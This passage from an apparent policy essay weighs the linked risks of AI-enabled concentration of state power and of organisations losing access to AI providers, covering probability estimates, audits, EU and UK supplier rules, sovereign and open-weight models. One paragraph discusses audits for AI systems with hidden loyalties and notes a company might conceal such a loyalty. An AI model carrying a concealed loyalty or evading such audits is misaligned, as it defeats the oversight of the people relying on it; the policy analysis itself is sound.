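Suppose there is a 10% chance that state power in a country will become concentrated within ten years, and a 20% chance that organisations there will lose access to a major AI provider for at least a month in the same period. If the two events were independent, the chance of both would be 0.10 × 0.20 = 2%.

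They probably aren't independent. A ruler with few checks could suspend a provider without having to persuade a court or legislature. If concentrated power raises the chance of losing a provider to 50%, the chance of both is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) = 0.10 × 0.50 = 5%

This is two and a half times the first answer. But if the overall chance of losing a provider is still 20%, the link makes it less likely that at least one of the harms happens, because they occur together more often. The chance of at least one is 10% + 20% − 5% = 25%, compared with 28% if the events were independent.

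Because the two harms are linked, losing a provider is also evidence for concentrated power. The 20% chance of losing a provider includes a 5% chance that both harms occur, which is a quarter of the total. Someone who learned only that a month-long loss had occurred should therefore raise their estimate for concentrated power from 10% to 25%, even if the loss did nothing to cause it.

Expected harm is less sensitive to the link. If the harms simply add up, their combined expected harm is the same whether or not they are linked. The link matters when each makes the other worse, for example because journalists lose their research tools just as a ruler begins to arrest opponents. Suppose concentrated power does 100 units of harm, losing a provider does 5, and both together do 120. The expected harm is then

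0.10 × 100 + 0.20 × 5 + P(A and B) × 15

which is 11.3 if the events are independent and 11.75 if they are linked. An analyst who cares mainly about the average could almost ignore the link, but one who is planning for the worst case could not.

### Measures that make the harms less likely

Audits for hidden loyalties reduce the chance that a secretly disloyal system reaches an army or a ministry. If that chance is 4% without audits, it falls to 1% if auditors catch three-quarters of such systems and to 3% if they catch a quarter. In the experiment by Marks and colleagues described earlier, success depended on access to the model's training data, so a law that guarantees auditors this access could do more good than one that only requires an audit. But the experiment involved four teams and one model, and a determined company might hide a loyalty much better.

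Audits don't help when a system is openly loyal to the leader. Legal limits on government use are meant for this case, but they often have large exceptions. The EU's AI Act restricts police use of live facial recognition in public places, but doesn't apply to systems used only for military or national security purposes. The Pentagon's policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but doesn't ban autonomous weapons.

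Experience with ordinary surveillance suggests that procedural rules can have a large effect. The FBI can search for information about Americans in messages that US agencies collected from foreigners abroad. Starting in 2021, it required staff to select this database deliberately and to get a lawyer's approval for large batches of searches. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence reports that the FBI used about 3 million search terms concerning Americans in the year ending November 2021 and about 119,000 in the following year. One set of cyber investigations accounted for more than half of the earlier total, so the new rules can't have caused the whole drop.

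These limits worked on staff who generally followed instructions. They would do less against a leader who controls both the agency and its lawyers, so Forethought also recommends outside oversight of the most advanced AI projects. For example, a legislature could have the right to inspect records of how officials use an AI system and to use the same system. This would make it harder for a head of government and an AI company to seize power together (route D2). Nobody has yet tested such oversight on AI as powerful as Forethought has in mind.

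Providers can also make failures less likely through better engineering, as Cloudflare does by introducing changes gradually. Customers can't do this for them, so most of what customers can do affects how much harm a failure causes.

### Measures that limit the damage

A fallback reduces the harm from an outage without making the outage less likely. The British bank Monzo runs its main systems in Amazon's cloud and keeps a much simpler backup bank in Google's. If the main systems fail, customers can still pay by card and see their balances. Monzo says the backup costs about 1% as much to run as its main systems. A hospital could likewise keep a basic tool for its few urgent tasks instead of a copy of everything.

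Organisations need to test their backup systems, which can fail for simple reasons, such as an expired password or a model that responds differently to the old instructions. Moving some real work to the backup for an hour each month would reveal most such problems. It would also show staff how long the move takes.

Portable systems shorten that time. If an organisation can move its work in two days instead of waiting 18 for its provider to return, it avoids eight-ninths of the loss in the simple model used earlier. The EU's Data Act has required cloud companies to remove obstacles to switching since September 2025, and from January 2027 it bans charges for leaving. It is too early to measure the law's effect, and it doesn't remove the work of rewriting instructions that a customer has spent months adapting to one AI model.

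Research on pilots suggests which skills need the most practice. Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a flight simulator with different levels of automation. The pilots could control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the plane's position without a map display and noticing when an instrument had failed. If AI has similar effects in other jobs, drills should have staff make decisions without it, which is harder than entering data by hand. Sixteen pilots are a small sample, though, and flying may differ from medicine or law.

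Term limits and courts play a similar role for state power, because they can shorten or reverse an abuse. A two-term limit keeps an elected president's rule to about eight or ten years, provided the president obeys it. Versteeg and colleagues (2020) studied presidents around the world since 2000 and found that about a third of those who reached the end of their permitted time tried to stay longer. Courts seldom stopped these attempts, and those that failed usually did so because of popular resistance. Term limits are therefore less reassuring in a world of cheap AI surveillance, which makes such resistance more dangerous for those who take part.

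Courts were more effective in the Anthropic dispute. Lin suspended the government-wide ban 27 days after Trump announced it, which allowed civilian agencies to resume using Claude. But the label that the Washington judges upheld has lasted nine months. They refused to suspend it in April partly because they saw only a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judges are often reluctant to overrule a government on national security, the area where AI may give it the most power.

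Courts and term limits can also make abuses less likely, because a leader who expects to lose in court may not attempt them. An analyst should include that deterrence in the estimate of likelihood, and the shorter duration of abuses in the estimate of scale.

### Rules on critical suppliers

Financial regulators have gone furthest in treating dependence on technology providers as a shared risk. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), the regulation whose definition of concentration risk appeared earlier, has applied since January 2025. It requires banks and insurers to keep a register of their technology suppliers and to plan how they would leave the important ones. These plans mainly reduce the scale of a failure.

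DORA also lets European supervisors designate a supplier as critical, based on how many important institutions use it and how hard it would be to replace. They can then inspect the supplier and recommend changes, which may make failures less likely. If the supplier refuses to provide information or allow inspections, they can fine it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover each day for up to six months. For a company with €100 billion of annual turnover, that is at most about €2.7 million a day, or €500 million over six months.

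The first list of critical suppliers, published in November 2025, had 19 names, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but no company that specialises in AI models. Britain has a similar regime, under which the Treasury designates suppliers and the financial regulators oversee them. The regulators' rules took effect in January 2025. A year later, Parliament's Treasury Committee complained that the Treasury hadn't designated any suppliers, and urged it to designate major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026. It is unclear whether either regime had added a specialist developer such as Anthropic or OpenAI by December 2026.

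The existing European list still covers part of the AI supply chain, because many banks use Claude through Amazon's cloud and OpenAI's models through Microsoft's. Supervisors can examine whether those clouds are likely to fail, but they have much less influence over whether a developer retires a model or changes its terms.

Neither regime could have cancelled the US order that made Fable 5 unavailable in June 2026, but a bank with a working exit plan would have suffered less from it. There is no good evidence yet of how much either regime reduces losses. A fair test would compare how quickly regulated banks and similar unregulated companies recover from the same outage.

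These rules also give governments some extra leverage over providers. As a last resort, national authorities in the EU can make financial firms stop using a critical supplier that ignores its overseers' recommendations. This power is reasonable if a supplier is careless about security, but a government could misuse it to punish a supplier. Its use should therefore require clear grounds and be subject to a right of appeal.

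### Measures that trade one harm for the other

**A single national AI project** would bring a country's leading developers together under government direction. Supporters argue that one project would be easier to protect from foreign spies and could slow down for safety without losing to a domestic competitor. In November 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

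Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson (2024) argued the opposite in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* They thought a single project would probably make concentration of power worse, and that its benefits for security and for slowing the race were uncertain. If businesses also relied on that project, they would have no alternative provider when it failed or when the government excluded them. Oversight by the legislature and the courts could reduce the concentration of power but would do little about the dependence on one provider. Both risks would be lower if the project were limited to the most dangerous research and ordinary AI were left to competing companies.

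A **sovereign model** is one that a country controls itself, often through public ownership, so that no foreign company or government can withdraw it. In September 2025, Swiss public universities released one called Apertus, which they had trained on a public supercomputer. Such a model can be useful even if it is worse than the best American ones. Hospitals could keep using the better service and switch to the national model only when they lost access, accepting lower quality for a few weeks.

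A state that owns an AI model could remove safeguards, read users' requests or cut off its critics without a company's permission. The danger would be greater if public services and newspapers relied on the model. It also depends on who controls the model. The Swiss universities published Apertus's weights and documented its training data, so outsiders can run and examine it without the state's approval. A secret model run by an interior ministry would protect the country equally well from a foreign cutoff but wouldn't protect citizens from their own government. Sovereign models usually also need foreign chips, so they don't end dependence on other countries.

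No provider can remotely withdraw an open-weight model that a customer has downloaded, and opposition parties and journalists can use such models too. But the developer can't prevent misuse either. In November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted Meta's Llama model for military purposes, although Meta's licence prohibited this. The adapted model was small and probably not very powerful, but a developer would be just as unable to prevent misuse of a more powerful open-weight model.

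How much open-weight models increase state power depends on how much companies' refusals limit the state. A government with its own skilled developers, or with a choice of obedient suppliers, gains little from open weights, while its opponents may gain a lot. A poorer government that couldn't otherwise obtain surveillance AI gains more. Open-weight models do not remove a ruler's other advantages, such as larger data centres and access to private records.

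When a government uses more than one AI supplier, public services are better protected from an outage, a price rise or a company's sudden refusal. The Pentagon took this approach in July 2025, when it gave contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. On 24 February 2026, Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors who had never raised concerns like its own. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic.

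Having several suppliers to choose from also weakens refusal as a check on the government, because it needs only one of them to agree. A single supplier could block the government by refusing, but that check doesn't justify relying on one company, which might refuse a proper request or simply fail. It would be better for legislators to set the same minimum limits for every supplier, so that no company could win a contract by offering to drop them.
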